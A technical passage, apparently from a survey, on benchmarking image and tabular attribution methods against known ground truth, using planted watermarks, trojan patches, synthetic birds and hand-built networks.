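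A method could go further and search directly for the deletion order that makes the output fall fastest. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Wang and Wang optimised the deletion score this way and obtained sequences that maximise the change in output without reflecting how the model behaves. Extremal Perturbation, which Li and colleagues describe, already searches for the image regions whose alteration changes the output most. A high deletion score for such a method mainly confirms that its search succeeded. Using a different fill-in value in the test would make the test more independent, but it would then measure the effect of a different change from the one the attribution describes.

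## Hiding a known signal in the training data

Deletion tests are used to infer what an existing model relies on. Experimenters can also determine this in advance by planting a signal in the training data. They insert a feature such as a watermark, arrange the labels so that no model can predict them well without it, and check whether the trained model's attributions point to it. The test images contain the same watermark as the training images, so the model is never tested on damaged images.

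### Making the model depend on the signal

Linking a feature to the label doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues put dogs and birds on different backgrounds and expected a correct attribution to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify the pictures accurately from the animal alone, the background alone or both together, so an attribution that highlighted the dog might have been right.

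To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues first make the original features less useful. For two classes, the procedure has four steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Insert a feature, such as a watermark, according to the new label.
3. Train a network on the altered images and the new labels.
4. Check the network's accuracy on altered test images, then compute the attributions.

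Even a network that recognised the original class perfectly would match only a fraction $r$ of the new labels. If $r$ were below one half, it would do better to give the opposite answer every time. Without the planted feature, its expected accuracy therefore can't exceed

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r).$$

With $r = 0.8$, for example, a network with 95% accuracy must use the watermark for some of its predictions. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random, and only the watermark can predict them. A network could beat the limit by luck, but the chance of correctly guessing 95% of 200 random labels is less than one in $10^{40}$.

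### What the attributions highlighted

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with random labels on pairs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. For one of the two labels, they altered part of each image by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, adding noise or adding a watermark. About 70 of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. If $R$ is the region that the alteration can affect, the score is the share of the attribution that falls inside it:

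$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}.$$

Since only the alteration predicted the labels, they expected a share close to 100%, whatever the size of the region. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would score about 40%.

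Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rose, a network's reliance on the alteration must have grown, and the share of attribution that SHAP gave to watermarks rose too. For most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was slight or noisy. They recommend that developers test an attribution method on a model with a known signal before using it on the model they care about.

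When $r$ is above 0.5, the birds also help to predict the label, and a network can rely on both the birds and the watermark. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value to find the smallest share that the watermark should receive. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the network is perfect. Its accuracy is 50% with neither the bird nor the watermark, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% with the watermark. Adding the watermark raises accuracy by 50 points if it comes before the bird and by at least 20 if it comes after, an average of at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70%. In general, the smallest share is $1.5 - r$. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its shares for the other alterations did not. This is weaker evidence than the test with random labels, because the limit comes from dividing up accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides up the output for one image.

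Even with random labels, a network that uses the planted signal to reach high accuracy may also respond to other features. Suppose the watermark adds 10 to a logit and its absence subtracts 10, while the other pixels add or subtract up to 2. The network is always right, yet a correct attribution gives the other pixels some credit. The formula also takes absolute values, so scores that cancel in the output still count. If 10,000 pixels outside the region have scores of +0.001 and −0.001 in equal numbers, their total contribution is zero, but they count as much as a watermark with a score of 10. Zhou and colleagues argue that other features must distract the networks very little, since the networks made errors on at most 5% of images. But a feature can change the logit without causing an error, so when the region's share is 69%, the other 31% may still be correct.

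### When the signal is missing

A network that has learned to treat a watermark as evidence for one class can also treat its absence as evidence for the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the watermark's region as correct in every image, including those without one. The attributions often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. One reason may be that the network predicts the other class by default unless it detects the watermark. Another is that when methods such as LIME alter an image, they can easily hide a watermark but are unlikely to create one.

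DeepLIFT's result would depend on the reference. If neither the image nor the reference has a watermark, a region that is plain black in both gets a score of zero. A reference with a watermark could reveal the effect, but the user would already have to suspect the watermark. Averaging over references from the training data might also work, because some of them would contain the watermark.

Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, found the same weakness using synthetic models designed so that each pixel's contribution was known. Widely used attribution methods failed to show when an input belonged to a class because it lacked some feature. They also highlighted every copy of a pattern when only some copies affected the output. A test that plants one watermark per image can't detect the second error.

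### Triggers planted in a trained network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted signals in a network that could already classify photographs. They trained it for two more passes through the data, pasting a small patch onto one in every 3,000 images and changing the label. A smiley face, for example, made the network classify images as bullfrogs. Such a hidden response is called a trojan or backdoor, and the patch is its trigger. Each of the four patches fooled the network on at least 85% of the intended images, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The change in classification when the patch is added is evidence that the network uses the trigger, so the experiment doesn't need random labels.

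They ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, including DeepLIFT, on 100 images with triggers. The correct map had a 1 at every pixel under the patch and a 0 everywhere else. They scaled each attribution to lie between −1 and 1 and compared it with the correct map using L1 distance, which is based on the absolute differences between matching pixels. They also scored an edge detector and a blank map of zeros for comparison. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but only occlusion regularly beat the blank map.

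Casper and colleagues point out that an attribution can be informative without beating the blank map, since it can alert a person to the trigger without covering all of it. But they don't consider the blank map a strong baseline, because an attribution that highlighted only a single pixel under the trigger would beat it.

Both points follow from the choice of distance. The table gives scores for four maps of a 100-pixel image in which the signal covers 8 pixels, about the same proportion as the patches do.

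| Map | Total L1 distance (low is good) | Correlation | Cosine similarity | Share on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 8 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| 1 on the signal, 0.1 elsewhere | 9.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 47% |
| 1 on a quarter of the signal, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 on the signal and on 24 other pixels, 0 elsewhere | 24 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 25% |

The second map separates the signal from the background perfectly, and its correlation with the correct map is 1. Its L1 distance from the correct map is still larger than the blank map's, because its small background scores add up over 92 pixels.

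Later in 2023, Casper and colleagues revised the paper, using correlation instead of L1 distance and adding a second network, VGG19. This time they compared the methods only with the edge detector, and occlusion was again the only one that beat it consistently. The gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and sampled Shapley values did modestly better than the edge detector on average. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP did not, so DeepLIFT's weak result isn't due only to the L1 distance. Because the experiment used Captum's methods as provided, it tested DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, probably with the default reference of all zeros.

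The test suits occlusion unusually well because the trigger is one compact patch, and covering it removes the cause of the answer. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can struggle with very small features, very large ones, and groups of features that work together. The correct map is also incomplete for the two of the four triggers that each work on only one class. For example, a strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a goose, but the network had learned to ignore the strawberry on other images. The wolf was therefore part of the reason for the answer, but the test counted any credit it received as an error.

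Casper and colleagues add that trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, because planting one tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the answer. They are also unsure how much a failure on their benchmark should count against a method.

In later trojan tests, researchers tried to make the ground truth more reliable. *SPADE* (2023) reports an experiment on 21,121 photographs that the network classified correctly without the patch and assigned to the trojan's target class with it, so the patch is known to change the answer for every image. Simplifying the network before computing the attributions raised LRP's average score from 90.15 to 96.56, and the score improved for all four triggers. The original network's complexity may therefore account for some of the errors in its attribution maps.

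In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that an earlier trojan benchmark did not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction. Their test replaces the pixels that an attribution highlights in each triggered image with the matching pixels from the clean version. If the attribution has found the trigger, this restores the original photograph, and the network should return to its original answer. Using pixels from the same photograph avoids much of the damage that grey or black pixels cause in a deletion test, but an image with a half-removed trigger can still be an off-distribution input.

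### Objects pasted into scenes

Judging which of two situations should give a feature more credit is easier than judging exactly how much credit it should get. Yang and Kim (2019) based their BAM benchmark on this idea in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, in every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

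Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, but raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. A pasted dog should therefore get more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. Among the feature attribution methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks.

In a finer version of the test, Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes. In the first network's training images, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so they were a strong clue to the scene. For each later network, Yang and Kim added dogs to one more scene class, until dogs appeared in every class and no longer helped identify the scene. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first network and from 95% to 93% for the last. Only Grad-CAM's attributions closely followed this decline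 in the dogs' importance.

Zhou and colleagues criticise this design because a network could ignore the dog and recognise the forest. The fall of 19 percentage points shows that the first network used the dog for some images. But it still classified 78% of the forests without a dog correctly, so we can't assume the dog deserved high attribution in every image.

Yang and Kim also adjusted a dog's pixels until adding it to a scene hardly changed any of the network's logits. They then checked whether the attribution in that region changed by more than 10%. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the dog much more attribution than the part of the scene it covered. Yang and Kim suspect this is because many methods multiply scores by the input, which gives highly visible features more weight. DeepLIFT, which they did not test, similarly multiplies by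 the input's difference from the reference.

This last test can penalise correct attributions, because a dog that leaves the logits unchanged may still affect the network. Its head might raise a logit by 5 while its body lowers it by 5. Scores of +5 and −5 would then be accurate and add up to zero, but Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so the dog would appear to receive undeserved credit.

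### Shapes on noise and clutter

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted much simpler signals. Their images are 64 pixels wide and contain shapes made of four blocks, one like a T and one like an L, on white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T in the top left marks one class, and an L in the bottom right marks the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes have the same positions, but their pixel values multiply the background instead of adding to it.
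- **Moving shapes:** the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- **Matching signs:** every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign, so neither shape predicts it alone.

They tested 16 attribution methods on models that were usually at least 80% accurate, and no method was best in every case. With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter beat nearly all of them on the moving-shapes and matching-signs tasks, even though it only detects edges, without using the model. Results could also vary greatly between models. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, a fully connected network and a convolutional network were both at least 99.5% accurate, but the attributions for the convolutional network were much better.

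Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use the background beside a shape to cancel the noise on the shape, much as the linear model in the previous section could use its uninformative features. Such features are called suppressor variables. The benchmark counts importance assigned to them as an error because it checks scores against the data ground truth, even though a model may use them.

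A model may also need only part of a shape, such as the corner that distinguishes a T from an L. Clark and colleagues therefore measure the share of the attribution that falls on the shapes, as Zhou and colleagues do, because this doesn't penalise an attribution for leaving out part of the signal. They also use the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to move the attribution's mass until it matches the correct map, which penalises near misses less than distant ones. When they compared four idealised maps, the one that marked only the shape's outline had the worst earth mover's score, although a network might well recognise a shape by its edges.

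The same problem arises in the test by Domeniconi and colleagues, who placed geometric shapes on *Where's Waldo?* drawings and used cosine similarity to compare the attributions with the shapes. In the table above, cosine similarity is 0.5 both for a map that marks a quarter of the signal and for a map that marks all of it plus three times as many background pixels. The first map could be exactly right if the network uses only that quarter.

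Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes mainly to check other scores, including some that people use when there is no correct map. They ran ten attribution methods, including DeepLIFT, on four networks and measured how closely each score tracked cosine similarity. The least reliable was Average Drop, which measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of an image remain. A map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect score. The most reliable was their own score, ARCC, which combines ROAD with measures of how compact and how stable a map is.

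They then applied ARCC to 1,000 ordinary photographs. DeepLIFT scored highest of the ten methods on VGG11, a convolutional network (0.54), and lowest on Swin-Tiny, a transformer (0.07). These scores are only indirect evidence of accuracy, because ARCC was chosen for its agreement with cosine similarity, which assumes that a network uses the whole shape.

### Signals that stand out

A planted watermark might attract attribution just because it is bright and has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a watermark, so it helped to tell the animals apart. In another, half of each had one, so it gave no information about the animal. A third had no watermarks. The table shows how well the networks told dogs from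 cats, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with the clue | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful clue | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network relied on the watermark, since its score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet the attributions were similar for all three networks. With five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, pixels in the watermark's region typically got about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

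Some of this attribution may be faithful. The network that never saw watermarks in training did slightly worse when they appeared in the test images, so they affected its output. The similarity between the first two networks' attributions is harder to justify, because the watermark misled one network and barely affected the other's accuracy. Someone who saw the watermark highlighted could not tell which network had learned the shortcut.

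Clark and colleagues then inverted the colour scale so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well, but several methods generally gave the watermark less attribution than the same region without it. The choice of reference may explain part of this. Inverting the scale turns an all-zeros reference from black into white, which is much closer to a bright watermark. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scores both depend on the difference between the input and the reference, although the study did not include DeepLIFT.

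The result also raises doubts about what LRP showed for the horse classifier in the first section, because LRP might have highlighted the watermark whether or not the classifier used it. However, cutting out the watermark and pasting it in had independently confirmed that the classifier used it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one standard type of convolutional network, used default settings for the attribution methods, and did not control how much information the animals themselves provided.

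A conspicuous signal in a benchmark can make a method look better than it is, so Clark and colleagues recommend planting signals that blend in with the rest of the image. Similarly, in the earlier bird experiments, SHAP gave watermarks less of the attribution when Zhou and colleagues made them less visible, even though hidden signals are the ones people most need attribution methods to find.

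## Measuring the true importance inside a controlled model

A planted signal shows which feature a model has to use, but not how much the trained model relies on each part of an input. Experimenters can measure that reliance in the model itself by changing one part at a time and recording how the output changes. They can also build the network by hand, so that they know what every weight does.

### Birds with removable parts

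Cutting part of an object out of a photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the network's training data. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this off-distribution problem with computer-drawn birds. There are 4 designs of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail, which give 2,592 combinations, and Hesse and colleagues picked 50 at random as the species. The 50,000 training images include birds with parts missing. If several species share the remaining parts, the label is divided equally among them. The network therefore learns to handle a bird without a beak, so removing the beak from a test image doesn't produce an unfamiliar picture.

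The true importance of a part is how much the logit for the correct species falls when the computer redraws the bird without that part. The attribution's score for a part is the sum of its scores for the part's pixels. Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts by each measure and compute Spearman's correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings. They rescale it to $(1 + \rho)/2$, so a random ranking averages 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An attribution whose only error is swapping the two most important parts has a correlation of 0.9 and scores 0.95.

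The benchmark study tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network, none of which included DeepLIFT. Every method was weak on this score. The methods tended to find the important regions but could not reliably rank them. Among methods that work with many kinds of network, integrated gradients had the best average across all the benchmark's tests, but the order of the methods changed from one network to another.

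Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be at fault, or that one number per part may be too simple a description of the network. The second problem would also affect their ground truth, which, as they acknowledge, assumes that each part acts separately. The parts are often redundant because only 50 of the 2,592 combinations are species. A bird that loses its beak still matches just one species about 94% of the time. A network could therefore give the same answer after any single part is removed, much like the saturated network in the first section. The "true" ranking might then depend on small differences in the logit, and an attribution that shared the credit among redundant parts could score badly without being wrong.

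### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to three more kinds of data. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour. A part's importance is again how much the model's output falls when the part's pixels are set to zero, and every pixel in the part gets the same true score.

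For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded every point's distance from the centre, which gave a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To measure the importance of a part, they removed that part from the picture and traced the outline again.

The tables have three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A network with three hidden layers learned to predict whether

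$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

For this network, the true importance of a feature is the change in output when the feature falls by a single step of 0.01. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose this definition because the altered row is always a valid input and nobody has to pick a reference.

They compare the attribution $e$ with the truth $g$ in three ways:

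- **Similarity** is $\sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$, with both sets of scores scaled to add up to 1. A perfect match gives 1.
- **AUC** is roughly the chance that an important pixel outranks a randomly chosen one, so guessing gives 0.5. They do not use it for tables.
- **KL divergence** is $\sum_j g_j \log(g_j / e_j)$. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows large when the attribution gives almost nothing to a feature that matters.

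The table shows the averages. RISE covers random parts of the input and records the output, and LORE uses artificial examples similar to the input. DeepLIFT is Captum's implementation, run with an all-zeros reference.

| Method | Silhouettes: similarity | Silhouettes: AUC | Silhouettes: KL | Tables: similarity | Tables: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 | 0.636 | 2.011 |
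| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 | – | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 | 0.560 | 3.806 |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.784 | 1.204 |

On the silhouettes, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients tie for the highest similarity and LIME has the lowest, but LIME has by far the best scores on the other two measures. LIME and Kernel SHAP score whole regions that a separate program marks out. These regions follow the edge of the bird, so the background gets little credit, which raises AUC. The low similarity scores show that neither method divided the credit correctly among the bird's parts.

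The similarity scores also vary widely around their averages. DeepLIFT's scores have a standard deviation of 0.429, close to the maximum of 0.485 for scores between 0 and 1 with the same average. Many individual scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 1, so the average describes few of the images, and the difference of 0.002 between the averages for DeepLIFT and the gradient means very little.

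DeepLIFT was not included in the time-series test, where the classifier was not an ordinary neural network. RISE had the highest similarity, at 0.522, followed by LIME at 0.442. Kernel SHAP scored 0.007, possibly because it treated each of the many time steps as a separate feature. The classifier was right only about 63% of the time, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this doesn't invalidate the test, because the true importance comes from the model's behavior even when its predictions are wrong. A bigger concern is that removing a part can shorten the outline and shift all the later points, so the change in output may partly reflect the shift.

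### Why the gradient wins on tables

The gradient's near-perfect score on the tables probably comes from the definition of the truth. This is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. A step of 0.01 is so small that the change in output is almost exactly the slope times 0.01:

$$g_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

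Scaling the scores to add up to 1 removes the factor of 0.01 and leaves the gradient. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients used a reference of zero, so they divided up the effect of moving all the way from zero to the input.

The two questions have very different answers in this task. At the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the first sine is near its peak, so the first feature contributes most of the weighted sum of sines that is later compared with 0.6. Lowering that feature slightly, however, has little effect on the sum.

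| Question | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Share of $x_3$ | Similarity to the one-step truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of lowering each feature by 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Contribution since zero | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

For a plain sum like this one, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the values in the third row when the reference is zero. The trained network also has a threshold, which changes the exact numbers for the methods that use this reference. The threshold multiplies all three slopes by the same factor, so the gradient's shares stay the same.

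The one-step definition still uses a reference, which is the input one step lower. If DeepLIFT's reference had been the same row with every feature lowered by 0.01, its multipliers would have almost equaled the slopes, and it would have scored about as well as the gradient. The test therefore shows that the gradient is the best of these methods for predicting the effect of small changes, but not which method best divides up the difference from zero.

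### Exact Shapley values as the standard

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses a different ground truth in its benchmark, XAI-Bench. The benchmark draws features from a known probability distribution, so it can compute the average prediction for any set of known features. It uses these averages to calculate Shapley values without estimating how the features are related, then measures how closely each method's scores correlate with those values.

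One experiment used a neural network and features with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, scored 0.930 against the Shapley values, compared with 0.810 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME. The breakDown method, which repeatedly picks the feature with the greatest effect on the output, came last with −0.127. But it came first on monotonicity, which tests whether the effects of features, added one by one, grow in the order the attribution predicts. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown's way of choosing features suits this test particularly well, although its lead was small (0.562, against 0.525 for random scores).

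SHAPR also had an advantage because it estimates the same conditional averages that define the true importance. These averages can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, as in the earlier example of two equal features, whereas filling in the missing features independently does not. Liu and colleagues call the conditional version "true to the data" and the independent version "true to the model", and their software can compute both.

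A method can rank first on one metric and last on another for the same model. With a decision tree trained on data simulated to resemble wine measurements, SHAPR scored highest on the Shapley values metric, at 0.945. On ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model, it came last of seven methods, below the random scores. XAI-Bench did not include DeepLIFT.

The definition of ground truth can therefore determine which method scores best, because it favours methods that measure the same quantity. A one-step truth favours gradients, conditional Shapley values favour SHAPR, and a truth based on single removals favours occlusion. The result is still useful to someone who needs that particular quantity, but it doesn't rank the methods in general.

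A ground truth that comes from the data instead of the model can also favor a particular method. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, defines the true attribution as the input times the gradient of the formula that generated the labels. His method multiplies the input's difference from the average by the trained network's gradient, filtered to keep mainly the directions in which gradients often point across the training data. On a task with interacting features, its rankings had a correlation of 0.534 with the truth, compared with 0.466 for SHAP. Plain input times gradient had a correlation of only 0.431, even though it has the same general form as the truth.

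The filter may have helped by removing some of the network's real behaviour. The network had fitted every training label, including the random errors, but was right on only 84% of new examples, so it may have learned to respond to features that were pure noise. Filtering out those responses would bring the scores closer to the formula but further from the network, and would count as an improvement under Katakam's benchmark.

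### A network that counts colours

A trained network can be perfectly accurate without using every feature its designers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show this in *AttributionLab* with a network that was always right on its training data. They meant the objects in the centre and at the edge of each image to matter, but the network used only those at the edge. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand.

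Their main network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. It first needs to recognise exact brightness values, and ReLUs can do this for whole numbers. The function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x - i) - \max(0,\, x - i - 1)\big)$$

is 1 when $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ leaves 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue detectors all output 1, which the network checks by adding them up, subtracting 2 and applying another ReLU. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Every pixel of the target colour therefore raises the target's probability equally, and every pixel of a competing colour lowers it.

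Zhang and colleagues score attributions with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the attribution covers them). They count an F1 score of 0.5 or more as a pass, a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT's rules with several references, passed when they ignored the signs of the attributions but failed when they checked positive and negative attributions separately, because it often gave opposite signs to pixels that had the same effect.

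Integrated gradients and occlusion both passed when the reference was the same dark grey as the images' background (a value of 20 for red, green and blue), but both failed when it was black, a common default. Grey pixels differ from a black reference, so they can receive scores even though they are only background. In an ordinary photograph, nobody would know which of the two references was right.

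Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check deletion tests against a known answer. They built a version that responds unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, to imitate what trained networks do with unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by their deletion scores and by their agreement with the truth. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Sensitivity-n checks whether the scores of a set of features add up to the effect of removing that set.

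| Test | Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours | Unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Unfamiliar inputs made every test less accurate, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the ground truth. But even without unfamiliar inputs, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the ground truth, so removing such inputs would not be enough to make these tests reliable.

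### Interactions, cancellation and jumps

When a method fails on a network that performs one large task, the failure may not reveal which operation caused it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each perform one simple operation, much as a unit test checks one piece of a program. They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers on the same tasks. The table gives the average squared error of the scores, so 0 is perfect. All the methods are Captum's versions, and the Shapley values are estimated from a sample of orders.

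| Behaviour | DeepLIFT, built | DeepLIFT, trained | Integrated gradients, built | Integrated gradients, trained | Shapley, built | Shapley, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Meaningful zero | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
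| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.034 |

DeepLIFT was exact on the built networks for everything except cancellation. However, Lee and colleagues define the true importance for interactions and cancellation by removing two features in a fixed order, and which method is right depends on that order.

In the interaction test, a category determines the weight of a number. Suppose the weight is 1 for category 0 and 3 for category 1, and the input is the number 2 in category 1, so the output is 6. Lee and colleagues set the number to zero first. The output falls from 6 to 0, so the number scores 6 and the category scores 0. Changing the category to 0 first would lower the output from 6 to 2, so the category would score 4 and the number would score 2. The Shapley value averages the scores from the two orders,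 so the number scores 4 and the category scores 2, which counts as an error in this test.

For cancellation, Lee and colleagues remove the features in the opposite order. Suppose one feature would add 3 to the output, but a second feature cancels this contribution, so the output is zero. Removing the second feature first raises the output to 3, so the second feature scores −3 and the first scores 3. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives both features zero, because the ReLU that combines them has the same output as on the reference. The Shapley values are 1.5 for the first feature and −1.5 for the second, half the expected scores. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which Captum lacks, gives the same values. If the test removed the first feature first, both expected scores would be zero, and Rescale would match them.

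The test for a meaningful zero is meant to cover cases such as a heart rate of 0, where the zero is important information. Lee and colleagues say that such a feature should ideally get a nonzero score, but they define the true score as the change in output when a feature is set to zero. A feature that is already zero doesn't change, so its true score is always zero. DeepLIFT's perfect result therefore doesn't show that it can detect a meaningful zero. Detecting one would require a different reference, such as a normal heart rate.

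Lee and colleagues have no true scores for jumps, where a tiny change in the input abruptly changes the gradient, so they measure how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. A lower value is better. On the built networks, DeepLIFT and input times gradient both got 1.896, and the sampled Shapley values got 0.825. On the trained networks, DeepLIFT got 17.5, input times gradient 96.6 and the sampled Shapley values 1.0. This fits DeepLIFT's design, since its multipliers smooth out the threshold of a single ReLU, but small input changes can still have large effects on the scores in a network with many layers.

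One of the tests also exposed a mistake in Captum. The test includes features that add the same amount to every class's logit. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting a feature's average score across the classes when explaining logits, which should give these features a score of zero. Captum subtracted the average when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits. Lee and colleagues measured an error on these features of 62.9 for probabilities and 0.991 for logits, and the logit error fell to zero when they subtracted the average. A benchmark with simple, known answers can therefore catch programming errors even when people disagree about the right attribution in harder cases.

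### Inputs that cannot matter

It is easier to agree that an input should get no credit than to agree on how much it should get. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, uses this in a test called DiFull. The test arranges four photographs in a square and cuts connections in a trained image network so that each class score depends on just one photograph. Any credit given to another photograph is therefore an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

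Gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were nearly perfect because a cut connection has a slope of zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it gives each map of detected patterns a single weight for the whole square, including the photograph that wasn't used. RISE gave noisy results because each random mask covers pixels in several photographs at once.

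Rao and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but it should pass too, since its multipliers also go through the weights and a weight of zero passes nothing back. Passing is only limited evidence that a method is accurate because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't measure how well the method divides the credit within the connected photograph.

Passing also depends on how the connection is removed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, adds LRP, which also did nearly perfectly. But it warns that someone could build an equivalent network in which LRP gives credit to irrelevant inputs. DeepLIFT has the same weakness. An earlier section gave two ways of writing $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ that receive DeepLIFT scores of (4/3, 2/3) and (3/2, 1/2) at (2, 1). A network that computes both and subtracts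 the second from the first always outputs zero when the inputs are not negative. DeepLIFT would still give the two inputs scores of −1/6 and 1/6 at that point. These scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, even though neither input affects the output.

### From built networks to trained ones

Zhang and colleagues treat their test as a way to rule methods out. One failure disproves the claim that a method is faithful on all networks of a certain kind, but passing on one network doesn't prove it. Failing on their network may not matter in practice if training would never produce a network made of exact colour detectors, and Zhang and colleagues accept that theirs doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They also saw DeepSHAP give mixed signs to neighbouring, similar pixels in photographs classified by a trained network. This suggests that the problem is not confined to their design,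 but they had no known answer to check those scores against.

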